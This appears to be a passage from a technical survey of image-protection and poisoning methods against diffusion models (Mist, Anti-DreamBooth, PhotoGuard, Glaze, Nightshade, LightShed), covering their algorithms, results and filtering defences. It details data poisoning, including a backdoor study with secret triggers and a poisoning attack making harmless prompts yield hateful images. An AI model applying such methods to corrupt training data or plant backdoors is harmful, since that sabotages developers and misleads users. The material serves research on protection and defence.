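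Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined this with an attack on the encoder. People often describe Mist as an encoder attack, but that is only one of its three modes. The default mode attacks both parts:

maximise over δ: w × ‖n − n_θ(x′_t, t)‖² − ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x + δ)‖

Here n is the noise added, n_θ is the denoiser's prediction, and x′_t is the protected picture at noise level t. The program averages the result over many noise levels and samples. The first term grows as the denoiser's predictions get worse, and the second shrinks as the picture's features approach those of a target picture y. The weight w, normally 10,000, balances the two terms. Mist limits the change to 17/255 per pixel.

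Glaze makes a separate target for each picture, while Mist uses the same one for all, a dense pattern of the word "MIST". The choice of target strongly affects how well the protection works. In one test of the encoder mode with DreamBooth, 88% of imitations resembled the source paintings without protection. A plain black target reduced this to 28%, and a photograph of a building reduced it to zero. Liang and Wu suggest that a black picture works less well because it has no content to mislead the model.

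They compared the modes on paintings by Van Gogh, generating 50 pictures for each setting. The table gives the percentage classified as similar to the source paintings by an automatic measure, so lower figures mean better protection. In the columns marked "cropped", the trainer first cut 64 pixels off each edge and enlarged the picture again.

| Mist mode | Textual Inversion | Textual Inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
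|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90 | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| Encoder only | 4 | 72 | 26 | 58 |
| Denoiser only | 2 | 18 | 38 | 96 |
| Both (default) | 22 | 44 | 10 | 72 |

Attacking the denoiser worked best against Textual Inversion, which leaves the denoiser unchanged. DreamBooth retrains the denoiser, which can then adapt to the perturbed pictures, and the protection disappeared after cropping. Trainers rarely change the encoder, because the denoiser has learned to work with the features the encoder produces. An encoder targeted by a perturbation is therefore usually the same after fine-tuning.

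These results only weakly support a combined attack for an owner who doesn't know the trainer's method. Each figure is based on 50 pictures in the style of one painter. Changing the weight w also shifted the results in no clear pattern, and two other weights did better than the default against Textual Inversion when the trainer did not crop the pictures.

### Anti-DreamBooth

Anti-DreamBooth also attacks the denoiser, but takes into account that the trainer will change it. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, designed it to stop people from making fake pictures of a particular person. The owner's computer keeps a stand-in for the trainer's model and repeats this cycle:

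1. Copy the stand-in and fine-tune the copy on clean photographs of the person.
2. Change the perturbations to increase the copy's error in predicting noise on the photographs to be published.
3. Fine-tune the stand-in itself on the newly perturbed photographs.

The loss in the second step is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model,

maximise over δ: average of ‖n − n_θ′(x′_t, t, c)‖²

where θ′ stands for the copy's weights and c for the text prompt. A model that trains on the result fits the perturbations along with the face, and its pictures come out distorted.

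Le and colleagues tested the method on 50 people from each of two collections of face photographs, with four protected photographs per person. In one collection, a face detector found no face in 63% of the generated pictures, up from 7% without protection. In the other, the share rose from 10% to 31%. Forty people also rated sets of six generated pictures. On average, they found 4.72 of the six to be of good quality without protection and 0.42 with it. Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked almost as well on version 2.1.

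Anti-DreamBooth also tried steering the model towards a chosen picture, but this hardly worked. In the first collection, the face detector failed no more often than it did without protection. Steering apparently works better on an encoder, which stays fixed, than on a denoiser that is being trained. All of these tests used faces, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would protect a painter's style.

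### Protection against editing

Salman and colleagues developed PhotoGuard to protect pictures from being edited with existing models. For instance, a stranger might try to turn a photograph of two friends at a tennis match into a wedding picture. PhotoGuard's simpler method moves the picture's features towards those of a plain grey image by minimising ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(grey)‖², changing each pixel by at most 16/255. The edit then looks unrealistic, though it may still include the wedding suits requested in the prompt. A stronger method runs the whole editing process and tries to make the final picture grey, but it needs so much memory that the researchers could follow only a few of the denoising steps. They compared 60 edits of protected pictures with the same edits of the originals, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The average score was 0.75 for random noise of the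 same strength, 0.58 for the simpler method and 0.50 for the stronger one. Cropping a picture, rotating it or saving it as a JPEG may undo the protection, according to *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023). PhotoGuard also needs access to the editing model's internals, but *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that most of the strongest editors are now available only as online services. Salman and colleagues proposed that developers train future models to respond to existing perturbations, which would require the companies' cooperation.

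### Choices for the owner

An artist who uses these tools first has to decide how strong the perturbation should be. For Glaze, raising the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the protection rate only from 93.3% to 96.1%, while the share of artists willing to post the protected picture on their own website fell from over 92% to about 33%. On these figures, the lower setting is clearly the better choice. Many artists take the threat seriously, since about a third would accept plainly visible marks and over 80% said they already used watermarks or low-resolution copies.

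Strengthening the perturbation helps more with Anti-DreamBooth. Doubling the default per-pixel budget raised the face detector's failure rate from 63% to 76%, but also the average LPIPS distance from 0.21 to 0.40. Even the default distance is about four times Glaze's normal budget. LPIPS values from different papers are only roughly comparable, but a painter would probably notice the difference.

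The Glaze Project acknowledges that its perturbations are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, though it says version 2.0 improved this considerably. It also found that an attack that removes Glaze tends to work better on smooth pictures than on textured ones, which puts artists who work in flat colours at a further disadvantage. Glaze's web service now sorts each user's work into a broad style category and recommends a perturbation strength for it.

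A different loss might also make the perturbations less noticeable. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) reports that lowering the denoiser's error, instead of raising it, can also protect a picture. These perturbations followed the picture's edges and looked more natural.

Computing time matters most to artists with large portfolios. The first version of Glaze took an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. At those speeds, 200 pictures take four hours on the card and just over a day on the processor. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, told VentureBeat that Glaze 2 cut the time from four minutes to two on some older graphics cards, and from 50 seconds to 30 on others. Mist took about 65 seconds per picture in one comparison but needed 16 gigabytes of graphics memory,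 more than many home computers have. Artists without a suitable computer can apply for an invitation to WebGlaze, a free service that runs Glaze on a server at the University of Chicago.

The hardest problem is work that is already online without protection. Glaze's 87.2% rate with a quarter of the pictures protected is encouraging, but Anti-DreamBooth did much worse under similar conditions. When one of the four training photographs was protected, the face detector failed on 8% of the results, against 7% with no protection. The tests differ in many ways. A quarter of Glaze's 24 paintings is six pictures, which may influence a model more than a single photograph does, and artists may notice slight changes of style that a face detector ignores. Still, an owner should not count on Glaze's higher figure.

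Shan and colleagues point out that artists can gradually increase the protected share of their online work by posting new, protected pictures. Of the artists they surveyed who already had work online, more than 40% expected to add over 25% to it within a year. If they protect all the new pictures, at least a fifth of their online work will then be protected. This helps only if the trainer collects old and new pictures together. An imitator who needs just 20 pictures can choose ones from before Glaze existed, and the researchers accept that this leaves established artists exposed. Artists whose style has since changed are less exposed, and more than 81% of those surveyed said that theirs had.

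### What the current version of Glaze covers

As of November 2026, the newest version is Glaze 2.2 for Windows, which adds support for recent Nvidia graphics cards, according to the Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*. The program is free and runs on the artist's own computer without uploading any pictures. The developers keep the source code private to make attacks harder to design.

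Glaze's developers describe it as protection against people who fine-tune a model to copy an individual artist, whereas their tool Nightshade is for base models. They say that taking a screenshot, cropping, resizing, compressing or adding noise does not break Glaze. They also say the protection is not permanent, because a future method could expose pictures that are safe today. They know of two published attacks, one of which led them to strengthen version 2.1.

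Glaze's developers warn that it has little or no effect when the base model has already learned a style, such as Impressionism, Van Gogh's style or popular kinds of anime. In the original evaluation, Glaze protected historical painters almost as well as living ones, but the imitator in that test always fine-tuned the model on protected pictures, which shifted it away from what it had already learned. Someone who wants an imitation Van Gogh can skip the fine-tuning and prompt the base model directly, without using the protected files.

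## Poisoning a concept in a base model with Nightshade

Nightshade, the second tool from Glaze's developers at the University of Chicago, targets the training of the base model. It alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns a false meaning for a word. In the developers' example, the model learns that "dog" means cat. The owner publishes photographs that plainly show dogs and have captions about dogs, but whose features, as a model computes them, resemble those of cats. If enough of these pictures enter the training data, people who ask the finished model for a dog will get a cat.

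### Concept sparsity

A base model may train on hundreds of millions of pictures. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that many people expected datasets this large to make image generators naturally robust to poisoning.

Nightshade's developers argue that the number of poisoned pictures should be compared with the number of pictures of the targeted concept, not with the size of the whole dataset. A model learns what "dog" means mostly from pictures whose captions mention dogs, and most words appear in few captions. The developers call this concept sparsity. They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million captioned pictures from the web, often used to train image generators. Over 92% of the concepts appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the pictures, or 240,000.

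A thousand poisoned pictures would be one in 600,000 of the whole collection. But if they all targeted one concept with 240,000 clean pictures, there would be one poisoned picture for every 240 clean ones. If the concept had 10,000 clean pictures, there would be one for every ten.

The developers also counted pictures linked to related words, since a model also learns about dogs from captions about puppies and terriers. *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), a dissertation with a chapter on Nightshade, plots both counts. In each, a few concepts are very common and many are rare.

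### Mislabelled pictures as a baseline

The simplest way to exploit sparsity is to mislabel pictures. The attacker captions ordinary photographs of cats as dogs and puts them where a trainer will collect them. The developers found that 500 to 1,000 such pairs could corrupt a single concept. On SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion, the effect was obvious with 1,000 pairs but not with 500.

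This attack has three weaknesses. Anyone who looks at a picture and its caption can see that they don't match, and a CLIP-style model can often detect the mismatch. Mislabelled photographs are also inefficient, because the model doesn't learn the same thing from each one. One cat may be asleep in a basket and another half hidden behind a curtain. Finally, the attack is of no use to an illustrator who wants to publish a drawing of a dog, because it requires publishing a picture of a cat instead.

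Researchers call mislabelled pairs "dirty-label" poison. Nightshade makes "clean-label" poison, in which the caption correctly describes what a person sees in the picture and the false information is in the perturbation.

### How Nightshade makes a poisoned picture

The algorithm needs a collection of captioned dog pictures and a copy of some image generator. It has three steps:

1. **Select prompts.** The program picks captions that the generator's text encoder places close to the word "dog". A caption such as "a dog running on a beach" qualifies, but one that mentions a dog in passing does not. Each caption comes with its own picture, which the program will perturb.
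2. **Generate anchor images.** The program asks the generator several times for "a photo of cat". The results serve only as targets, and nobody publishes them.
3. **Optimise.** For each dog picture, the program takes an anchor image and searches for a small change that brings the dog picture's features close to those of the anchor.

If x is the dog picture, a the anchor image, δ the perturbation and Φ the image encoder, the third step is

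minimise over δ: ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(a)‖², with LPIPS(δ) no larger than 0.07

The trainer's model then receives cat-like features paired with a caption about a dog, so it learns to turn noise into cat-like features when given the word "dog". The perturbation keeps its effect throughout training because the encoder normally stays fixed.

The other two steps make each poisoned picture more potent. Using captions that are mainly about dogs concentrates the effect on the word "dog". Generated anchors tend to show typical cats in full view, and they resemble one another more than photographs of cats do, so the poisoned pictures all push the model in a similar direction.

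The search is much like Glaze's, but the target is a picture of another animal, probably in another pose and against another background, instead of a restyled copy of the original. The perturbation budget is a little larger, at 0.07 compared with Glaze's usual 0.05. Computing one picture took 94 seconds on average, so a set of 200 would take a little over five hours.

The first step assumes more control than most owners have. An artist can choose the title and description of a picture on their own website, but not the caption that a trainer pairs with it.

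### Results on single concepts

The developers tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned pictures. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, were pretrained models that they trained further on 100,000 captioned pictures each. DeepFloyd works on pixels instead of latents. The developers used a CLIP model and human raters to check whether the generated pictures showed the wrong concept.

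The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures for a concept, and more than 84% of the time with 200. The baseline needed at least 500 mislabelled pictures.

Evidence from inside the models supports the explanation. Image generators connect words to parts of a picture through cross-attention, and researchers can map the areas that respond to each word. In the poisoned models, the map for "hat" highlighted the shape of a banana, and the map for "handbag" highlighted the shape of a fork. Ding and colleagues, from the same laboratory, saw the same effect when they added 200 poisoned samples to a fine-tuning set of 20,000. The word "bird" produced a chandelier, and its map followed the chandelier's outline. When they poisoned "fish" instead, "bird" still produced a bird.

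When the developers computed the perturbations on one model and used them to poison another, the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time. The perturbations transferred much better than most jailbreak images do, probably because the attack works as long as the second model represents the picture in a similar way. Parts of the models were also closely related. According to Ding and colleagues, SDXL's encoder has the same structure as the one in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, though SDXL's developers retrained it on better pictures.

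The damage also spreads to related words. After training with 200 poisoned dog pictures, SDXL also produced wrong pictures for nearby concepts such as "puppy" and "wolf". *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this spread to similar words sharing structure inside the model. Poisoning "fantasy art" likewise damaged related prompts but had little effect on unrelated ones. Both attacks could also work on the same model at once, giving it false meanings for "dog" and "fantasy art".

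This spread makes the attack harder to avoid, because a user can't get around it just by asking for a puppy. Outside evidence of such spread comes from a different attack. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion so that harmless prompts, such as one for a photo of a cat, would produce hateful images. The poisoning also affected other prompts, which the researchers traced to how similar the concepts were in the model's representations.

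### Collapse when many concepts are poisoned

Most surprisingly, once the developers had poisoned 250 concepts in a single SDXL model, it produced poor pictures even for prompts unrelated to any of them.

Ding and colleagues studied this collapse, which they call "implosion", in more detail. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs and poisoned up to 500 common nouns, with 40 samples for each. They compared samples perturbed with Nightshade's published research code to mislabelled ones. They tested each model on five pictures of each of 1,000 concepts, half of which they had never poisoned. They counted a picture as correct if its CLIP score for the prompt was above a threshold that 90% of a clean model's pictures pass.

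| Concepts poisoned | Poisoned share of training set | Correct pictures, Nightshade | Correct pictures, mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 73% | 65% |
| 250 | 20% | 62% | 43% |
| 500 | 40% | 57% | 36% |

Nightshade damaged unpoisoned concepts about as much as poisoned ones. When 250 concepts were poisoned, the share of correct pictures fell to 62.5% for unpoisoned concepts and 60.4% for poisoned ones. The cross-attention maps of the worst models showed only scattered noise instead of the outlines of objects. Perturbed pictures are harder to spot than mislabelled ones, but they did considerably less damage.

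The results for 100 poisoned concepts don't fit well with the success rates for single concepts. With 40 Nightshade samples for each poisoned word, 81% of the pictures for those words still counted as correct, more than for the unpoisoned words. In the original tests, 50 samples were enough for the attack to succeed at least 70% of the time. The CLIP threshold is lenient, so some wrong pictures may have passed, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was not among the original four models. Even so, 50 samples may not be enough for every model.

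Ding and colleagues found that poisoning 100 concepts with mislabelled pictures damaged newer and older models differently. SDXL's share of correct pictures fell from 88% to 56%. The share for the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 fell only from 91% to 85%, but many of its pictures became a single block of colour, and the share that passed a test of visual appeal fell from 95% to 29%. A model trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs fell from 76% correct to 52% when 500 concepts were poisoned.

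### Why many false meanings might break a model

Ding and colleagues explain the collapse by how hard it is to match all the pictures in a training set to their captions. For a picture x with caption y, they define the "alignment difficulty" as

AD(x, y) = α × D(x, y) + (1 − α) × S(x, y)

D is the distance between the picture and its caption according to a CLIP model, so a cat captioned "dog" has a larger D than a cat captioned "cat". S measures whether the picture relates to the rest of the training set as its caption does:

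S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ | D_img(x, xₖ) − D_txt(y, yₖ) |

Here N is the number of training pairs, and the sum covers every pair (xₖ, yₖ). D_img is the distance between two pictures, and D_txt is the distance between two captions. Suppose two pictures both look like cats and are only 0.1 apart, but their captions, "dog" and "cat", are 0.5 apart. Comparing them adds 0.4 to the sum. The researchers set α to 0.8, which gives most of the weight to the match between a picture and its own caption.

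They prove that, if the clean pictures and captions of different concepts are well separated, the poison can be chosen so that the difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They only conjecture the collapse itself, suggesting that at some point the associations become too complicated for the model to learn and it produces a weighted average of conflicting pictures, which may show nothing recognisable.

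Their experiments partly support this. Within each kind of poison, greater difficulty went with worse pictures, but the measure was not reliable for comparing the two kinds. Mislabelling 100 concepts gave a difficulty of 0.470 and 65% correct pictures, while poisoning 500 with Nightshade gave a slightly lower difficulty, 0.465, and only 57% correct. This is probably because the measure relies on a CLIP model, which still represents a perturbed image of a dog largely as a dog, while the generator's own encoder, which the perturbation targets, encodes it as something closer to a cat.

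The variety of concepts also matters. A model trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, learned the false meanings without losing the true ones. A model fine-tuned on 100 ImageNet classes began to collapse once more than 50 of them were poisoned.

Further training on clean data only partly restores a collapsed model. After Nightshade had reduced the share of correct pictures to 57%, another 5,000 clean pairs raised it to 66%, and 30,000 raised it to 73%, still well short of 90%. Ding and colleagues conclude that the practical solution is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the attack. If its model collapsed, a company that keeps such copies would lose training time but not the model.

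### How many pictures a real attack would need

These experiments are tiny compared with the training of a commercial base model, so the number of poisoned pictures has to be scaled up. Using the model trained from scratch, the developers varied the number of clean pictures related to the target concept and measured how many poisoned ones were needed for a 90% success rate. Poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the related clean ones were enough.

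For a concept with 240,000 clean pictures, 2% is 4,800. At 94 seconds each, one graphics card could produce them in a little over five days. A few hundred artists could supply the same number by publishing ten or twenty each.

This estimate applies the 2% rule far outside the range tested. The model's whole training set had a million pairs, so a concept with 240,000 pictures would have filled nearly a quarter of it. Nobody has shown that the relation holds for a much larger model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

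The estimate may also be too low for a common word. The 2% applies to all clean pictures with a related meaning, while the 240,000 figure includes only pictures whose captions contain the word. If pictures of puppies, terriers and wolves brought the total for "dog" to a million, the attack would need 20,000 poisoned pictures. For a rare concept with 5,000 related pictures, such as an unusual breed or a minor art movement, it would need only 100.

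The tests on already trained models may overstate Nightshade's strength in practice. A concept that appears in 0.04% of captions has 240,000 clean pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, but a random sample of 100,000 pairs contains only about 40 of them. Fifty poisoned pictures would outnumber the clean ones in that sample, and 200 would outnumber them five to one. The model saw many more clean pictures of the concept in its earlier training, but those are no longer in the training data to offset the poisoned ones.

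The developers found that the number of poisoned pictures required grew with the amount of related clean data. That makes 4,800 the best available guess for a concept with 240,000 clean pictures, but the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The 200 poisoned pictures also made up 0.2% of the update, and the same share of a set of 600 million would be 1.2 million pictures. The developers' measurement supports neither 1.2 million nor 200 as the number needed to attack a single concept in a set that large.

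However, companies do update finished models on new data, and a small update could be as vulnerable as the ones in these tests. It is less clear whether the effect would last. The developers measured it right after training on the poisoned images, but a company might then train on more clean images, and doing so partly repaired the collapsed models.

The 4,800 pictures would all have to shift the concept towards the same target. If some owners shift "dog" towards "cat" and others towards "chair", the model receives conflicting signals, and a clear effect would probably take more pictures. The pictures would also have to get past the trainer's filters. Nightshade's developers tested several filters and found them of limited use, but later work on detecting protected pictures, including a tool called LightShed, has made screening a more serious obstacle.

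Collapse is even harder to scale up. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, 250 poisoned concepts with 40 samples each made up a fifth of the fine-tuning data. A fifth of LAION-Aesthetic would be 120 million pictures. If each of the 250 concepts needed only 4,800 poisoned pictures, the total would be 1.2 million, but the 2% rule is for attacks on single concepts and may not hold for collapse. Artists are unlikely to reach even 1.2 million without a large, coordinated campaign.

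### Outside tests and newer models

No independent group appears to have published a replication of Nightshade under the developers' conditions, with perturbed images mixed into a model's training data. The follow-up by Ding and colleagues comes from the same laboratory. Shan's dissertation, completed in August 2025, reports results on the same four models as the original work.

The closest thing to an independent test of Nightshade is in *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies backdoors, hidden associations that take effect only when a prompt contains a secret trigger word. Wang and colleagues adapted Nightshade to plant backdoors so they could compare it and other methods with their own, Hydra. Eight simulated attackers took turns fine-tuning the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and each added its own false associations.

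With 50 poisoned concepts from LAION, human judges found the attacker's chosen subject in 82% of the pictures made with a trigger, and with 500 concepts, in 87%. As the number of concepts grew, the share of correct pictures from prompts without a trigger fell from 83% to 59%. Each figure comes from 100 pictures, with one judge per picture. The results confirm that Nightshade's method can create many false associations in one model. They are little help in estimating how many pictures an artist would need, because Wang and colleagues gave the attackers direct control of the model's training.

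The same experiment gives mixed evidence of the collapse. The loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts resembles what the Chicago laboratory reported. But the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) stayed between about 20 and 22, compared with 18.7 for the clean model. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better. On this measure, the pictures looked almost as realistic as before, even though many showed the wrong thing. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that FID is a poor measure of visual quality, so its stability doesn't rule out a collapse.

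There also seems to be no published test of Nightshade on the image generators of 2025 and 2026. Wang and colleagues tested Hydra on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a later model with a different design, and it succeeded about 95% of the time. Newer models can therefore still learn false associations, at least when an attacker can fine-tune them directly. This result doesn't show that perturbations computed on an older encoder would still work, or that a few of them would be enough.

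Nightshade's first step relies on captions that are mainly about the target word. Older datasets took their captions from the text of web pages, but trainers now generally use a vision-language model to write a detailed caption for each picture, according to Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. If that model correctly describes the perturbed picture as a dog, the attack can still work, though the new caption may spread the effect over many other words, such as "sofa" and "sunlight". If the perturbation also misleads the captioning model into writing "cat", the attack fails, because the generator receives cat-like features with a caption about a cat and learns nothing false about dogs.

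The paper, also from the Chicago laboratory, examines an attack on this newer process. The attack perturbs a picture so that the trainer's own captioning model describes it wrongly, replacing a correct label with a wrong one. The picture's owner would target the captioning model instead of the generator's encoder, and would no longer need to control the caption.

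## Screening a training set for protected or poisoned images

A developer can search a dataset for poisoned images before training starts. This is in some ways easier than screening uploads to a running service, because the developer can spend weeks on it, knows which encoder the model will use, and can discard clean images by mistake without upsetting users. But the dataset may hold hundreds of millions of images, of which perhaps a few thousand are poisoned, and those look normal and have correct captions.

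### General filters for bad data

Nightshade's developers tested five defences that do not depend on recognising Nightshade itself, against attacks using 300 poisoned pictures per concept. The table gives results for four of the defences. The high-loss and alignment filters also discarded 10% of the clean pictures.

| Defence | What the trainer does | Result against Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| High loss | Discards pictures on which a clean model makes large errors | Catches 47% of poisoned pictures, with 73% precision |
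| Text-image alignment | Discards pictures that match their captions poorly | Catches 47%, with 63% precision |
| Gradient outliers | Discards pictures that would change the model in unusual ways | Catches under 32% |
| New captions | Replaces every caption with a machine-written one | Lowers the attack's success rate by less than 6 percentage points |

The high-loss filter uses an image generator that has never trained on the poisoned data. The trainer adds noise to each picture and measures how badly the generator predicts that noise given the caption. A picture with cat-like features and a caption about a dog should cause a larger error than usual, but so do many clean pictures. A caption copied from a web page may be a joke, a file name or a list of keywords, and an unusual subject is hard to predict even from a good caption. The filter also discards some clean pictures that are worth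 keeping, since a model can learn a lot from subjects it predicts badly.

The alignment filter uses a CLIP-style model to score how well each picture matches its caption. This works on mislabelled pictures, but a CLIP-style model mostly still represents a Nightshade picture of a dog as a dog. The perturbation targets the generator's encoder, which learned a different task from CLIP's, so it can change that encoder's features a lot while barely changing CLIP's. A trainer might catch more poisoned pictures with an alignment filter built on the generator's encoder, which gives the dog picture cat-like features.

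A trainer can look for gradient outliers by calculating how each captioned image would change the model's weights and discarding images that would change them in an unusual direction. Clean web images vary so much that they also push the weights in many directions, so an unusual direction doesn't necessarily mean an image is poisoned. Nightshade's images all push the weights in a similar direction, so they form a group and are probably harder to pick out than isolated outliers.

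Replacing the captions fails for much the same reason as the alignment filter. The captioning model usually labels a poisoned image of a dog "dog", which is the caption the Nightshade attack requires.

The fifth defence is to watch for a sudden rise in the number of pictures of one concept. By the developers' 2% rule, an attack on a concept with 5,000 pictures takes about 100 poisoned ones. Even if the web never changed, a random sample would vary by about 70 pictures either way (the square root of 5,000), so 100 extra pictures would be unremarkable. For a concept with 240,000 pictures, an extra 4,800 would stand out against random variation of about 490, but not against a rise with an ordinary cause, such as a popular film about a dog. The number of pictures may not rise at all, because an illustrator who poisons a drawing of a dog would probably have posted the drawing anyway.

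### Why removing half the poison is not enough

A filter that catches 47% of 300 poisoned pictures leaves 159. In the developers' other tests, 50 were enough for the attack to succeed at least 70% of the time, so 159 are more than enough. Using the high-loss and alignment filters together would help only a little. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 84 poisoned pictures would remain, and the trainer would lose 19% of the clean ones.

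These filters matter more when the attackers have barely enough poisoned pictures. For the concept with 240,000 related clean pictures, an attack needs 4,800 poisoned ones under the 2% rule. The alignment filter removes 24,000 of the clean pictures, which lowers the number of poisoned ones needed in the final dataset to 4,320. But only 53% of the poisoned pictures get through, so the attackers have to publish about 8,150, or 70% more than before. That could defeat a volunteer campaign that had barely reached its original target. The trainer can't rely on this, because nobody knows in advance how many poisoned pictures are online.

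### Precision at web scale

Suppose one scraped picture in 10,000 is poisoned. A million pictures would then include 100 poisoned ones, and the alignment filter would flag 47 of them. It would also flag 99,990 clean pictures, so only about one flag in 2,100 would be correct, a precision of 0.05% compared with the 63% the developers measured.

The high-loss filter's higher precision seems to reflect a test set with a larger share of poisoned images. With a recall of 47% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a precision of 63% implies that about 27% of the test images were poisoned, while the high-loss filter's 73% implies about 37%. On the same dataset, the two filters would do equally well.

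Having staff check flagged uploads by eye would not help here, because a correctly flagged picture and a wrongly flagged one may both show a dog above a caption about a dog.

Low precision also matters less to a trainer than to an operator, who has to refuse or delay a customer for every false alarm. If a filter caught nearly all of the poison and wrongly discarded 0.1% of the clean pictures, about nine flags in ten would be wrong at this rate of poisoning, but the trainer would hardly notice the loss. The alignment and high-loss filters are unattractive because they discard far more clean pictures and still miss much of the poison. In a dataset of 600 million pictures, either one would throw away 60 million clean pictures to remove about 28,000 of the 60,000 poisoned ones.

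### How LightShed finds and removes a perturbation

General filters look for signs that a picture would be bad for training. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to recognise the perturbations themselves, which they could do because the protection tools are public. Glaze and Nightshade have together been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project page.

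The method has four steps:

1. **Make pairs.** The trainer collects clean pictures and runs the protection tool on them. Subtracting each clean picture from its protected version gives the perturbation.
2. **Train an autoencoder.** LightShed's autoencoder learns to suppress the subject of the picture and reproduce only the perturbation. For a clean picture, its output should be almost blank.
3. **Measure the output.** The program calculates the entropy of the reconstructed perturbation, which is a measure of how varied its pixel values are. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program flags the picture as protected.
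4. **Subtract.** To clean a flagged picture, the program subtracts the reconstructed perturbation from it.

The third step uses Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p(k) × log₂ p(k)

where p(k) is the share of pixels in the reconstruction that have the value k. If the reconstruction is blank, a single value has a share of 1 and the entropy is zero. If 1% of the pixels have a second value, the entropy is 0.08. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, LightShed's default threshold is about 0.07. If LightShed measures entropy in the same units, the autoencoder needs to find only a faint trace of a perturbation to raise the alarm.

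The fourth step subtracts the autoencoder's estimate of the perturbation from the image. If Nightshade raised a red value from 120 to 126 and the autoencoder estimates the change as 5, subtraction gives 121, which is close to the original. Most other removal methods redraw or blur the whole picture, but subtraction leaves a pixel unchanged if the autoencoder finds no perturbation there. Wherever the estimate is wrong, part of the perturbation remains or the program adds a new error.

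Subtracting a perturbation exactly usually requires the clean original. The trainer doesn't need the original of a scraped picture, because the autoencoder has learned from pairs of clean and perturbed pictures. Keeping Glaze's source code private doesn't prevent this, because the trainer only has to run the program to make the pairs. At the 94 seconds per picture that Nightshade's developers reported, making 10,000 pairs would take one graphics card about 11 days, or ten cards about a day.

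LightShed's code is available only to researchers, who must request it by email. This may slow a casual imitator, but a company that can train a base model could build its own version from the published description.

### LightShed's scores and what they show

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and passed 100% of clean ones. If it did as well on a dataset with 60,000 poisoned pictures, it would miss about 12, too few to have a noticeable effect when spread over many concepts. The alignment filter would miss about 32,000.

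LightShed also worked on Glaze and several other tools, and a single trained model could recognise perturbations from different tools. Its developers also trained a version for Mist. LightShed is therefore unlikely to rely only on a quirk of Nightshade's output, such as how the program saves its files.

As with an operator's detector, if a test produces no false alarms in n clean pictures, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The table applies this limit to a billion scraped pictures, assuming that one in 10,000 is poisoned and that the detector catches nearly all of the poisoned ones.

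| Clean test pictures, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate | False alarms per billion pictures | Lowest plausible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million | 3% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600,000 | 14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 | 50% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 99% |

The LightShed test probably included at least 4,000 protected pictures, judging by its true-positive rate of 99.98%. A single miss produces that rate only if there are about 4,000 to 6,700 protected pictures, and more misses would require more pictures. If the test also included 5,000 clean pictures, the perfect score on them would be consistent with a precision anywhere between 14% and 100% on the web.

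For a trainer who only wants to remove poisoned images, even the bottom of that range is acceptable, since it means losing at most 0.06% of the clean data. Someone using the flags to estimate how many artists have protected their work would need a much larger test. With 600,000 false alarms and 100,000 real detections, the estimate would be seven times too high.

Adding more test pictures of the same kind does not make the estimated false-alarm rate reliable if they differ from the pictures the trainer will scrape. Suppose that one web picture in a thousand is a scan of a printed magazine, and that the dots in the print always trigger the detector. A test on 30,000 digital paintings would show none of these false alarms, but a billion web pictures would produce a million. A trainer can check for this by running the detector on pictures from before 2023, which predate both Glaze and Nightshade.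 Hundreds of millions of these pictures are available, and any that the detector flags are false alarms.

The 99.98% figure also applies only to the perturbations LightShed was tested on. An image owner may choose a weaker setting, and developers may change how a protection tool works.

### Why the perturbations are recognisable

An autoencoder can only learn to reproduce something that follows a pattern. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* (Michael Martin, Garrick Chan and Kwan-Liu Ma, December 2025) looks for that pattern in the changes Glaze and Nightshade make to images. The researchers made four versions of each of nine pictures in different styles: clean, with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They ran all 36 images through LightShed without retraining it and recorded the network's internal activations.

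The four versions of each picture stayed close together, so the network's features still depended mainly on what the picture showed. But within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions were distinguishable. The version with both tools lay near the one with Glaze alone, which suggests that whichever tool an artist applies last has the larger effect. The network's second and third layers reacted most strongly to the perturbations, mostly in a small number of channels, each of which responds to one kind of visual pattern. The fourth and fifth layers hardly reacted.

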